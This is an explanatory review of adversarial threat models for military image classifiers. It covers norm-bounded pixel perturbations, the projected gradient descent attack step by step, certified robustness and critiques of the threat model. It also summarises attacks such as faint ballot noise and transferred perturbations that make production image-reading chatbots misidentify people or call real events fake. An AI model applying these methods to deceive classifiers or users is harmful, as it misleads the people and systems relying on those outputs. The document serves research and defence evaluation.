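# Small pixel perturbations and physically realizable attacks as threat models for military image classifiers

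## Threat models, norm-bounded perturbations and worst-case error

A military image classifier is a program that takes an image from a camera, an infrared seeker or a radar and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes, such as tank, truck or bus. Armed forces want such programs for finding targets and telling them apart from everything else in view. An enemy gains whenever the program errs, so a buyer needs to know its error rate both on ordinary images and when someone is trying to cause errors. The study of the second rate is called adversarial robustness.

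Most researchers have studied attackers who can change every pixel in a digital image by a tiny amount, which is called a norm-bounded perturbation. Others study physically realizable attacks, in which the attacker cannot alter the digital image directly and can only use paint, nets, the pose of a vehicle, decoys or interference with the sensor.

### What the software outputs and what its errors cost

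A classifier computes a score for each class from an image x and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores change gradually as the image changes, but the output changes only when another class's score overtakes the current highest. The images at which two classes tie for the highest score form the decision boundary, and an attack on the classifier moves an image across it.

An object detector also locates objects. It returns rectangles called bounding boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and discards boxes that score below a threshold set by its operators. It can therefore fail in more ways than a classifier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable stability, lists displaced boxes, collapsed boxes and flipped classes among the failures that small perturbations can cause.

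A false negative is a target that the software fails to report. In an air-defence system, it may be a drone that gets through; in a loitering munition, it is an armoured vehicle that drives on while the munition runs out of fuel. A false positive is a report of a target where none exists. In the least serious cases, a missile is wasted on a decoy. In the most serious, the software classifies a bus as a troop carrier and the weapon kills the passengers, or it classifies a friendly vehicle as hostile. Raising the confidence threshold usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off or which of the two errors a particular enemy would like to cause.

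### Threat models

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Building on earlier work in computer security, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) set out these parts for machine learning in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

The first part of a threat model is the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier labels a tank as anything other than a tank. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label, such as "bus", which is harder to achieve.

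Threat models also specify what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's internals and training data. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither but can submit inputs and observe the outputs, sometimes only a limited number of times. Military cases probably fall all along this range. An army that captures an intact drone may be able to read the model from its memory, while one that can only watch which of its vehicles get hit has very few queries and risks a vehicle on each.

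The last part is the action set, the changes that the threat model allows. Gilmer and colleagues, who call it the "action space", sort action sets largely by how tightly a human observer constrains the attacker. Under the tightest constraint, the attacker receives an image and may make only changes that no human could detect. Under a looser one, the attacker may make any change that preserves the content, and in the loosest case the attacker may submit any input. Norm-bounded perturbations are an attempt to quantify the tightest constraint, though its relevance to security is disputed.

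Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who moves second can collect examples of the attack and retrain, but one who moves first needs a model that withstands every attack in the action set. A defender who ships a munition with fixed software moves first, at least until the next update.

Gilmer and colleagues use "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker designed to make a model err, which would include a well-painted dummy tank. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly altered copy of an image that the model had classified correctly.

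### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose a classifier has to work in twenty equally likely conditions, each a combination of light, weather, viewing angle and background. In nineteen of them it never errs. In the twentieth, perhaps low sun on wet sand, it fails 80% of the time. Its random-sample error, the share of errors on inputs drawn at random from the stated distribution, is

(19 × 0% + 1 × 80%) / 20 = 4%.

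A tester who draws 1,000 pictures at random will see about 40 errors and correctly report 96% accuracy. If an enemy picks the conditions instead, by choosing when and where to drive, the same classifier is only 80% accurate.

Let e(c) be the error rate in condition c, p(c) the probability of that condition and A the attacker's action set. The random-sample error is the sum of p(c)·e(c) over all conditions. The worst-case error is the maximum of e(c) over the conditions in A, so it is undefined until A is specified. An enemy who cannot bring about low sun on wet sand cannot exploit this classifier's weakness. One who can bring it about half the time, and otherwise leaves the condition to chance, causes an expected error rate of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 4% = 42%.

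Pixel perturbations give the attacker much finer control, because each image gets its own change. An image counts as an error if any permitted change makes the classifier mislabel it. Random testing is nearly useless for finding such changes. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations are fairly easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

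A digital image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so that one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image equals 1/255. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and the attacked image is x + δ. A norm boils δ down to a single size. Three of them dominate:

- The L0 norm counts the entries that change at all: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of i with δᵢ ≠ 0. (Strictly it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)
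- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

L2 is the p = 2 case of the general norm ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which approaches L-infinity as p grows. Setting p = 1 gives the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker may use any δ whose norm stays within a fixed limit ε, the perturbation budget. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observe that researchers typically choose 1, 2 or infinity for p without examining how the choice affects the perturbation.

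The choice of norm affects which perturbations an attacker can use. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries per image. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 entries change by up to eight brightness steps at once, for a total L2 length of up to about 1.74. The usual L2 budget on the same images is 0.5, which allows a change of a little over two brightness steps in every entry, or of half the range from black to white in a single entry.

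Attacks with the same norm and budget can still distribute their changes differently across an image. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, gave attacks a fixed L1 budget and then also capped how much any one entry could change. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, attacks under caps of 32/255 or less spread their changes more thinly and kept a median of 97% of their original success rate.

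### Why tiny changes add up

The systematic study of these perturbations goes back to 2013, when Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by solving a small optimization problem for the input. Szegedy and colleagues independently found that deep image classifiers misclassify images that look identical to ones they classify correctly, and coined the term "adversarial example". In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation that requires only a weighted sum over many inputs, not a deep network.

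In a toy case, a linear classifier computes a score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b and labels the image "tank" if s is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels, each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker has an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.031 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.031 = 0.00031, but all 10,000 together lower it by about 3.1.

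If the signs are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical total is √10,000 = 100 times a single contribution, or about 0.03. The worst change therefore has a hundred times the effect of a typical random change of the same size. Random noise of this strength would almost never flip a picture with a score of 2, but the chosen pattern would.

In general, the worst change moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, and a random one typically moves it by ε‖w‖₂. When all weights are equally large, as here, the ratio between the two is the square root of the number of pixels.

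The toy classifier also shows that a model's apparent robustness can depend heavily on which norm defines the attacker's action set. Under an L0 budget, the attacker may change a limited number of pixels by any amount, but turning one pixel from black to white moves the score by only 0.01, so overturning a score of 2 would take at least 200 pixels.

### Projected gradient descent

Deep networks are not linear, but close to any one image most of them behave roughly as if they were. The part of the weights falls to the gradient, which says, for every entry of the image, how fast the loss rises as that entry goes up. (The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is.) Since the gradient changes as the image moves, it pays to take several small steps and look again after each. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this, and it became the standard attack after Madry and colleagues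 built their 2017 work on it. For an L-infinity budget, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the update as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) ),

where f is the model, y the true label, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection. Step by step:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
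2. Run the model, compute the loss against the true label, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of the image.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each image entry by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project. Any entry that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any entry outside the valid range from 0 to 1 goes back to the edge of that range.
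5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then see whether the model's answer is wrong.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues use a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten rounds during training. A perturbation entry that moves in the same direction every round therefore reaches its limit after four rounds. On the linear toy classifier, whose gradient never changes, four rounds would find the worst pattern exactly, ignoring pixels already near black or white. On a deep network, PGD finds a bad pattern, but nobody can be sure it is the worst.

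Madry and colleagues also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training. At each training step, PGD attacks the training images and the model learns from the attacked versions. Formally, adversarial training seeks the parameters θ that minimize the sum, over all training images, of the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ within the budget. PGD only approximates this maximum, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, training minimizes a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the finished model comes with no guarantee.

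### Robust accuracy and the trouble with failed attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated norm-bounded attack. Brau and colleagues formally define the ideal version as the probability that the model classifies an image correctly and gives the same answer for every point within distance ε of it. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, or clean accuracy.

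No one can check every point within ε of an image, so researchers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, defines three scores: clean accuracy, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, and accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. Apart from sampling error, accuracy under attack can only overestimate worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may find errors that the attacks used missed.

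Testing with only one attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results for face classifiers at a budget of 0.031, broken down by attack. One classifier, with a defence intended mainly for privacy, scored 95.0% on clean images. It scored 88.8% under the Square attack, which uses only the model's outputs, so a tester who ran only that attack would have judged it very robust. Its accuracy was 0.9% under a refined version of PGD and 0% under the full set of attacks, because every image that withstood one attack fell to another. An undefended model of the same design went from 95.8% to 0%, so the defence added no robustness at this budget.

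Randomness inside a model similarly misleads testers. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reported that classifiers built on a frozen image generator were markedly more robust than an ordinary network, without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues later re-tested this approach with an attack that averages over the model's random choices, and the robust accuracy dropped substantially. For the same reason, RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this kind of robustness, excludes defences that depend on randomness at run time.

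One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack does not rule one out, because a different search procedure or more computing time might find it.

### What a certified radius adds

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a certain distance of an image, called the certified radius, changes the model's answer. Because it is a proof rather than a search for attacks, it also covers attacks within that radius that nobody has thought of.

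For the linear toy classifier, the worst perturbation within ε changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. Since ‖w‖₁ is 100, a picture with a score of 2 is provably safe up to ε = 0.02, or about 5/255. The earlier attack succeeded because it used 8/255, which is above this limit. For deep networks, one way to get a guarantee is to build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate L, its Lipschitz constant. If the top score exceeds the second-highest by M, the certified L2 radius is M / (L√2).

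A large margin is weak evidence of robustness without a known limit on how fast it can shrink as the input changes. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 is enough to erase it. Spread evenly over the image, that perturbation changes each entry by roughly a third of one brightness step. The network whose rate is controlled has a certified radius of about 0.24.

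Randomized smoothing can produce certificates from any existing model. It runs the model on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes a vote among the answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two classes win shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the certified L2 radius is (σ/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)), where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the radius is about 0.58. Because the vote is a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The model also has to run many times for each image, which could be an obstacle for a seeker that must classify a target in a fraction of a second.

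Certificates have limits that matter for weapons. They show that a model's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. A model that confidently classifies a bus as a tank can have a certificate for "tank". Certificates also cover only the norm and distance used in the proof. A physical attacker cannot set pixels directly but may change the image by far more than that distance. The software that issues certificates can also have bugs. Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and colleagues, who exploited flaws in one certifier. The resulting model was certified on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, even though adversarial examples existed within the certified distance.

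A sound certificate and an attack together bound the true robust accuracy. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified at ε is a lower bound, and the share still correctly classified under the best known attack is an upper bound.

### The best robust accuracies so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench categories with ordinary models not trained to resist attacks. The table gives the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 images are the same small size as those in CIFAR-10 but cover 100 classes; ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

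| Test set and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Ordinary models score far below these figures under attack. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* reports that an ordinary transformer correctly classifies 97.88% of clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.00% under the most damaging attacks in the comparison.

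Robustness lowers accuracy on clean (unaltered) images, however. The most robust ImageNet model misclassifies about 21% of clean photographs, compared with 9% for the best ordinary model, and its error rate rises to about 38% under attack. Some of the gap on clean photographs comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the category. A buyer who expects few attacks could reasonably choose an ordinary model.

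The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may omit later progress, but the more recent results do not beat it on robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues report 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 94.35% and 71.31% of a 2025 recipe by Wu and colleagues. On ImageNet, their most robust model reaches 76.30% clean accuracy and 56.42% robust accuracy.

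Their CIFAR-10 model also shows why robust accuracy should be quoted with its perturbation budget. Its robust accuracy is 91.74% at 2/255 and 72.03% at 8/255. Under the L2 budget of 0.5, which it was not trained for, it scores 73.68%, while the leading model in that category scores 87.28%.

Improving robustness through scale alone looks likely to take a great deal of computation. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers fitted a trend that levels off at around 90%, and reaching that level would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. These figures are for thumbnail photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of eight brightness steps.

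## The case against small pixel changes as a threat model

Robust accuracy is a classifier's accuracy when an attacker is given random test images and may change each by at most ε. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who has to follow those rules and could not find one. The criticism came from within the field. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five co-authors, had also co-written the 2014 explanation of why tiny changes add up, and the 2018 paper notes his dissent on one point.

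### Five action sets

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action sets in all, here from the tightest to the loosest.

| Action set | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no human could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
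| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a human would take for a real input | A person banned from a site walks past face-recognition cameras while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

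Attackers often lose nothing by making visible changes, as in the boxing match example. People watching for free will put up with a cropped picture or an odd border, and real pirates do crop the video or film a television screen.

A tank crew hiding from a drone fits the content-constrained set best. The tank must still drive and shoot, but it doesn't have to resemble any earlier picture of itself, and the crew has some control over where and when the drone sees it. A team building a decoy has even more freedom, unless a person checks the image before the weapon fires, in which case the decoy must also look like a real vehicle. Neither the crew nor the decoy builders start from a finished image with a limit on how far they may change it.

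### The search for an attacker who needs invisibility

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make undetectable changes and "were unable to find a compelling example". They also reviewed the scenarios that other researchers used to justify the standard rules.

The most common motivating example was an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it and crash. The best-known demonstration, by Evtimov and colleagues, used stickers that anyone could see, so it broke the limit on pixel changes that the example was supposed to justify. It also took a lot of effort and expertise. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle. Wind knocks signs over too, so the makers of self-driving cars have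 to plan for missing signs even if nobody attacks them. Similarly, a military could hide a tank from an image classifier by covering it with a tarpaulin.

Another scenario was a subtly altered number plate that a traffic camera misreads. People can review the photographs, and a driver who receives someone else's ticket can contest it. An attacker would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, because human reviewers couldn't read it either.

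Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny, or may work longer before anyone detects it, but they object to treating invisibility as a strict requirement. An attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different image, and a test that forbids both will make the classifier look safer than it is.

### What a norm misses

Even if invisibility mattered, a p-norm would be a poor way to measure it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel is a large change under any of the usual norms, though hardly anyone would notice it.

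Shifting an image by one pixel can change it far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow. If a CIFAR-10-sized image is black on the left half and white on the right, moving it one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black. That column has 32 pixels with three color values each, so 96 values change by the full range. The L-infinity distance is 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. The L2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, almost 20 times the usual budget of 0.5. Most photographs have softer edges and would give smaller distances, but a camera on a moving drone produces shifts like this all the time.

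Images at the same L2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged, so no limit ε on that distance separates visible changes from invisible ones.

Gilmer and colleagues then tested a defended classifier under looser rules. The classifier, by Madry and colleagues, was the best available defence on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and had been trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. To keep the digit readable, the attack left every pixel within two steps of a bright one unchanged and altered the rest of the image freely. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

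A larger ε would not have fixed this. The altered images are so far from the originals that a ball around one digit large enough to include its altered versions would also include images of other digits. A classifier that gave the same answer throughout that ball would misclassify those other digits.

It's easy to read too much into this experiment. Digits on a blank background are much simpler than vehicles in a landscape, and nobody had trained this classifier to ignore backgrounds. Still, an enemy in the field often controls what surrounds a vehicle, and norm-bounded testing doesn't cover changes to those surroundings.

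### The test set attack and Goodfellow's dissent

The simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues consider is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits an unmodified image and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. The attack's success rate is the classifier's ordinary error rate, so any defence that raises that rate makes the attack succeed more often.

In Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary models on CIFAR-10, the test set attack succeeds about thirteen times as often against the model most robust to L-infinity changes as against the best ordinary model, though the two models also differ in design.

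Gilmer and colleagues conclude that people should presume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises ordinary test error. They reason that when the attacker's limits are unknown, a classifier that misclassifies a larger share of possible images should be easier to attack.

Goodfellow disagrees, arguing that the volume of errors seldom matters for security. He considers it more important whether an attacker can easily find the errors, whether many models share them and whether they can be repeated. His example is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step relative of PGD. The images it produces take up zero volume in the space of all images, yet most undefended models misclassify nearly all of them. Goodfellow seems to be right on this point, because a method that works almost every time is far more useful to an attacker than scattered errors that nobody can predict.

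He proposes choosing between models by estimating how often attackers will turn up. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers who use the threat model in the test. The robust model is the better choice when

q × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − q) × (accuracy lost on clean images).

In an example that the paper reproduces from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, one defence beats an undefended model only if attackers supply at least 7.1% of the inputs. Thresholds can also be calculated from Bunzel's figures, assuming that the ordinary models' accuracy drops to 0% under attack. On CIFAR-10, the robust model is 5.9 points less accurate than the ordinary model on clean images and 75.28 points more accurate under attack, so it does better overall only if attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs. On ImageNet, the robust model loses 12.2 points and gains 62.12, and the threshold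 is about 16%.

A classifier in a weapon may well face hostile inputs more often than that. But q counts only attacks of the kind used in the test, which don't include hiding a tank under a net. If every enemy uses only nets and decoys, q is zero for norm-bounded attacks, and the robust model is worth using only if its robustness carries over to nets and decoys. Goodfellow's rule is sound, but applying it requires the evidence about real attackers that Gilmer and colleagues had failed to find.

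### An enemy inside the data link

The norm-bounded threat model does fit one kind of military enemy, an intruder who can alter the image after the camera has taken it. The intruder might have access to the radio link between a drone and its ground station, or to the computer that prepares images for the classifier.

A common reply is that such an intruder has better options. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, judge that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical adversarial attacks for an attacker with access. Without having to keep a perturbation below ε, an intruder could slow the system down, flood it with false positives, alter the model's parameters or tamper with the step that rescales pixel values. In a weapon,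 the intruder might also freeze the video or change the reported coordinates.

This reply is weaker if the intruder wants to stay for a long time. An operator will probably notice a frozen picture within minutes, and someone will then look for the cause. If the model misses one type of vehicle more often than it should, its users may blame the weather for months. Subtle tampering could therefore be more useful than sabotage over a long campaign. Gilmer and colleagues concede some value to attacks that are hard to detect for the same reason.

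Small pixel changes are one subtle option, but an intruder could also change the model itself. Smith and Ingram cite work by Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, who changed the weights of face-recognition networks so that they failed only on chosen people. If the same method works on a vehicle classifier, the intruder could alter the model once without changing any images.

Small pixel changes look like the best choice only when the intruder can reach the images but not the model or its output, and a person is watching the same images. A compromised camera that feeds both a well-guarded computer and an operator's screen would meet these conditions. When nobody is watching a munition's images, the intruder has little reason to keep the changes small, except perhaps to mislead investigators who later recover the recordings. The digital-injection argument therefore limits the norm-bounded threat model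 to a few cases but does not rule it out. Smith and Ingram support their ranking with practical experience and published incidents, but they do not measure how often intruders choose each option.

### Ballots that voters do not notice

Gilmer and colleagues left open the possibility that someone would later find a system whose attacker needs invisible changes. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible example. Many US voters fill in a bubble on a paper ballot, and a classifier could decide whether each bubble is blank or filled. The attacker takes over a ballot printer and adds faint noise to candidate A's blank bubble so that the classifier reads it as filled. The noise has to be faint enough that the voter, who handles the ballot before the machine does, doesn't think someone has already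 marked it.

The voter then does one of three things:

- If the voter leaves the race blank, the machine counts a vote for A.
- If the voter fills in A's bubble, the ink covers the noise and A gets the vote as usual.
- If the voter fills in B's bubble, the machine sees two marks, and under the harshest rules officials discard the vote.

Suppose 50% of voters choose B, 48% choose A and 2% leave the race blank. Each unaltered ballot gives B a net gain of 0.02 votes on average, while each altered ballot gives A a net gain of 0.5 because all the votes for B disappear. The result flips, on average, if more than 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%, of ballots are altered. This assumes the noise fools the classifier every time, which is optimistic because printing and scanning change the pattern. Nearly 2% of all ballots would also register as double votes, which might prompt officials to look at the paper.

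Kamal and colleagues attacked classifiers they had trained themselves, not any system used in US elections. But their scenario does require stealth, because a voter who sees a half-filled bubble will ask for another ballot.

The attacker may not need indistinguishability. The voter has no clean copy for comparison and only has to accept the altered ballot as normal. A visible speck might pass as poor printing. The attack is therefore closer to the non-suspicious set. Keeping the perturbation's norm small is a convenient way to make the ballot look normal, but an attacker could use any other pattern that voters ignore.

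### Image analysts who rely on a model

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue more directly against Gilmer and colleagues. They accept that simpler attacks often work without being invisible, but describe a setting in which "imperceptibility itself is the property that enables harm". An attacker alters a picture so that a chatbot that can read images misidentifies what is in it. A user asks the chatbot what the picture shows and, seeing nothing odd in it, believes the answer.

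The attack uses ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255. The attacker has no access to the chatbot's internals, so they compute the perturbation on several public image models and hope it also works on the commercial one. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news" in the public models' internal representations. They then asked six production models whether the events were real, and the models called them fake in 37.5% to 100% of trials. In another test, with 90 altered portraits of ten public figures, four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person chosen by the attacker in only 22% to 54%. Images with prominent text were harder to alter convincingly, and for some, Zhang and colleagues raised the budget to 32/255.

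As with the ballots, the user never sees the original picture, so the attacker's image only has to look normal. But the model must classify the picture as something other than what the person sees, which makes small perturbations a natural tool. Zhang and colleagues have found a realistic use for norm-bounded attacks, even if the attacker's true constraint is somewhat looser than the norm.

A military image analyst could also give an enemy reason to keep changes too small to notice, but only in some kinds of work. Suppose a model searches thousands of satellite images and passes on those that seem to contain launchers. If it misses a launcher, the analyst probably never opens the image, so the enemy can use any disguise that fools the model, even a visible one. Now suppose the model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and an analyst has to confirm the result. An analyst who looks carefully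 will see a bus and overrule the model. An enemy who wants a false positive is better off with a convincing dummy vehicle, which fools both the model and the analyst.

Invisible changes are useful to an enemy when the analyst sees the image but trusts the model's classification over their own. This could happen with blurred infrared images, with radar images that few people can interpret, or under time pressure. The enemy also needs a way to alter the digital file. If analysts collect photographs from social media and ask a model to identify the equipment in them, an enemy who posts the photographs controls every pixel without breaking into anything. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar setting. The case for invisible changes is much weaker for a vehicle in front of a drone's camera. Soldiers expect vehicles to carry nets and strange paint, so a visible pattern may not arouse suspicion.

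### What real attackers have done

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software detects phishing pages, fake websites used to steal passwords. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks known for decades.

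A 2021 contest gave the same impression. Competitors had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues explain such results by arguing that an attacker will use whichever working method takes the least money and effort. Yet of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

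This evidence is suggestive for weapons but far from conclusive. A perturbation that nobody notices won't appear in an incident database, and armies rarely publish their failures. Criminals who send phishing pages in bulk spend little on each page, while a state might spend years and a great deal of money defeating one missile seeker. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by admitting that they can't yet prove their claim.

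Later papers have sometimes overstated the findings. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) says the 9,000 pages evaded the detector, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues say only that the detector was uncertain and that experts had to check them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that no one has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

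An attacker can also optimize without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps those that work best and repeats the process. An enemy who tries several paint schemes against a captured drone would be using much the same method. The record supports the claim that known attackers have preferred cheap methods, but not the claim that they never search for weaknesses in a particular model.

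### Restatements since 2025

Researchers who specialize in adversarial attacks have raised similar doubts. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked whether the field had any real attacks yet and urged researchers to study real systems with realistic threat models. He noted that norm-bounded perturbations don't matter for malware.

He also co-authored a more recent paper, *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which calls robustness to norm-bounded perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. *Position* is mainly about language models, where attackers face almost no limits and researchers struggle even to define success. Rando and colleagues see merit in the toy problem by comparison, because its clear rules let researchers compare methods and measure progress. They want each paper to say whether it studies a real security weakness or aims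 at scientific understanding. Gilmer and colleagues had made nearly the same request when they suggested presenting work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

The work on chatbots is the clearest move away from the 2018 position. Two of its four authors, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, also signed the 2025 statement, and they now call the robustness of image models a practical safety problem. The change reflects a new use of image models, in which people ask what a picture shows and trust the answer.

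Rando and colleagues also describe norm-bounded robustness as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness in general. That holds for any attacker who can make every small perturbation, such as someone who supplies the digital file. It doesn't necessarily hold for a crew with paint and nets, who can't set pixels one by one and so can't produce most of the patterns within ε of an image. A classifier could fail badly under PGD and still withstand everything the crew can do.

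## The case that small pixel changes reveal fragility

Some researchers accept that a crew with paint and nets can't produce most small perturbations, but still want to test classifiers against them because a failure may reveal a weakness that matters elsewhere. They make at least three claims. These failures may follow from the ordinary errors that models make on degraded images. They may show that models rely on patterns people ignore. Small perturbations may also be an easy test, since a trustworthy model should not change its answer when the picture hardly changes. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a weapons buyer could accept one and reject the others.

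### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under small perturbations are a symptom of the mistakes classifiers make on images with random noise, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Justin Gilmer had led the 2018 critique of the norm-bounded threat model, and Carlini was also a co-author of the 2019 paper. They asked how close to an image the nearest error should be, given how often noise causes one.

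For a flat decision boundary, the answer is exact. Suppose an image lies at L2 distance d from the boundary, and a tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, so that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many entries the image has. The classifier errs when this number exceeds d. If Ψ is the normal distribution function, the error rate in noise is

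μ = Ψ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ·Ψ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues consider a classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, which is heavy, visible grain of about 25 brightness steps. Since Ψ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the original image. The noisy copies are typically much further away, at a distance of σ√n for an image with n entries, or 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries. A well-chosen change is therefore enough to cause an error even when it is 24 times shorter than random noise that causes one only 1% of the time.

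The gap widens with the size of the image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 entries, so the typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8, from the clean image. The nearest error is still only 0.23 away, about 167 times closer. Spread evenly, a change of length 0.23 alters each entry by roughly 0.15 of a brightness step, which is too small to see. An error this close follows from just the flat boundary and the 1% error rate in heavy noise, neither of which is strange in a classifier.

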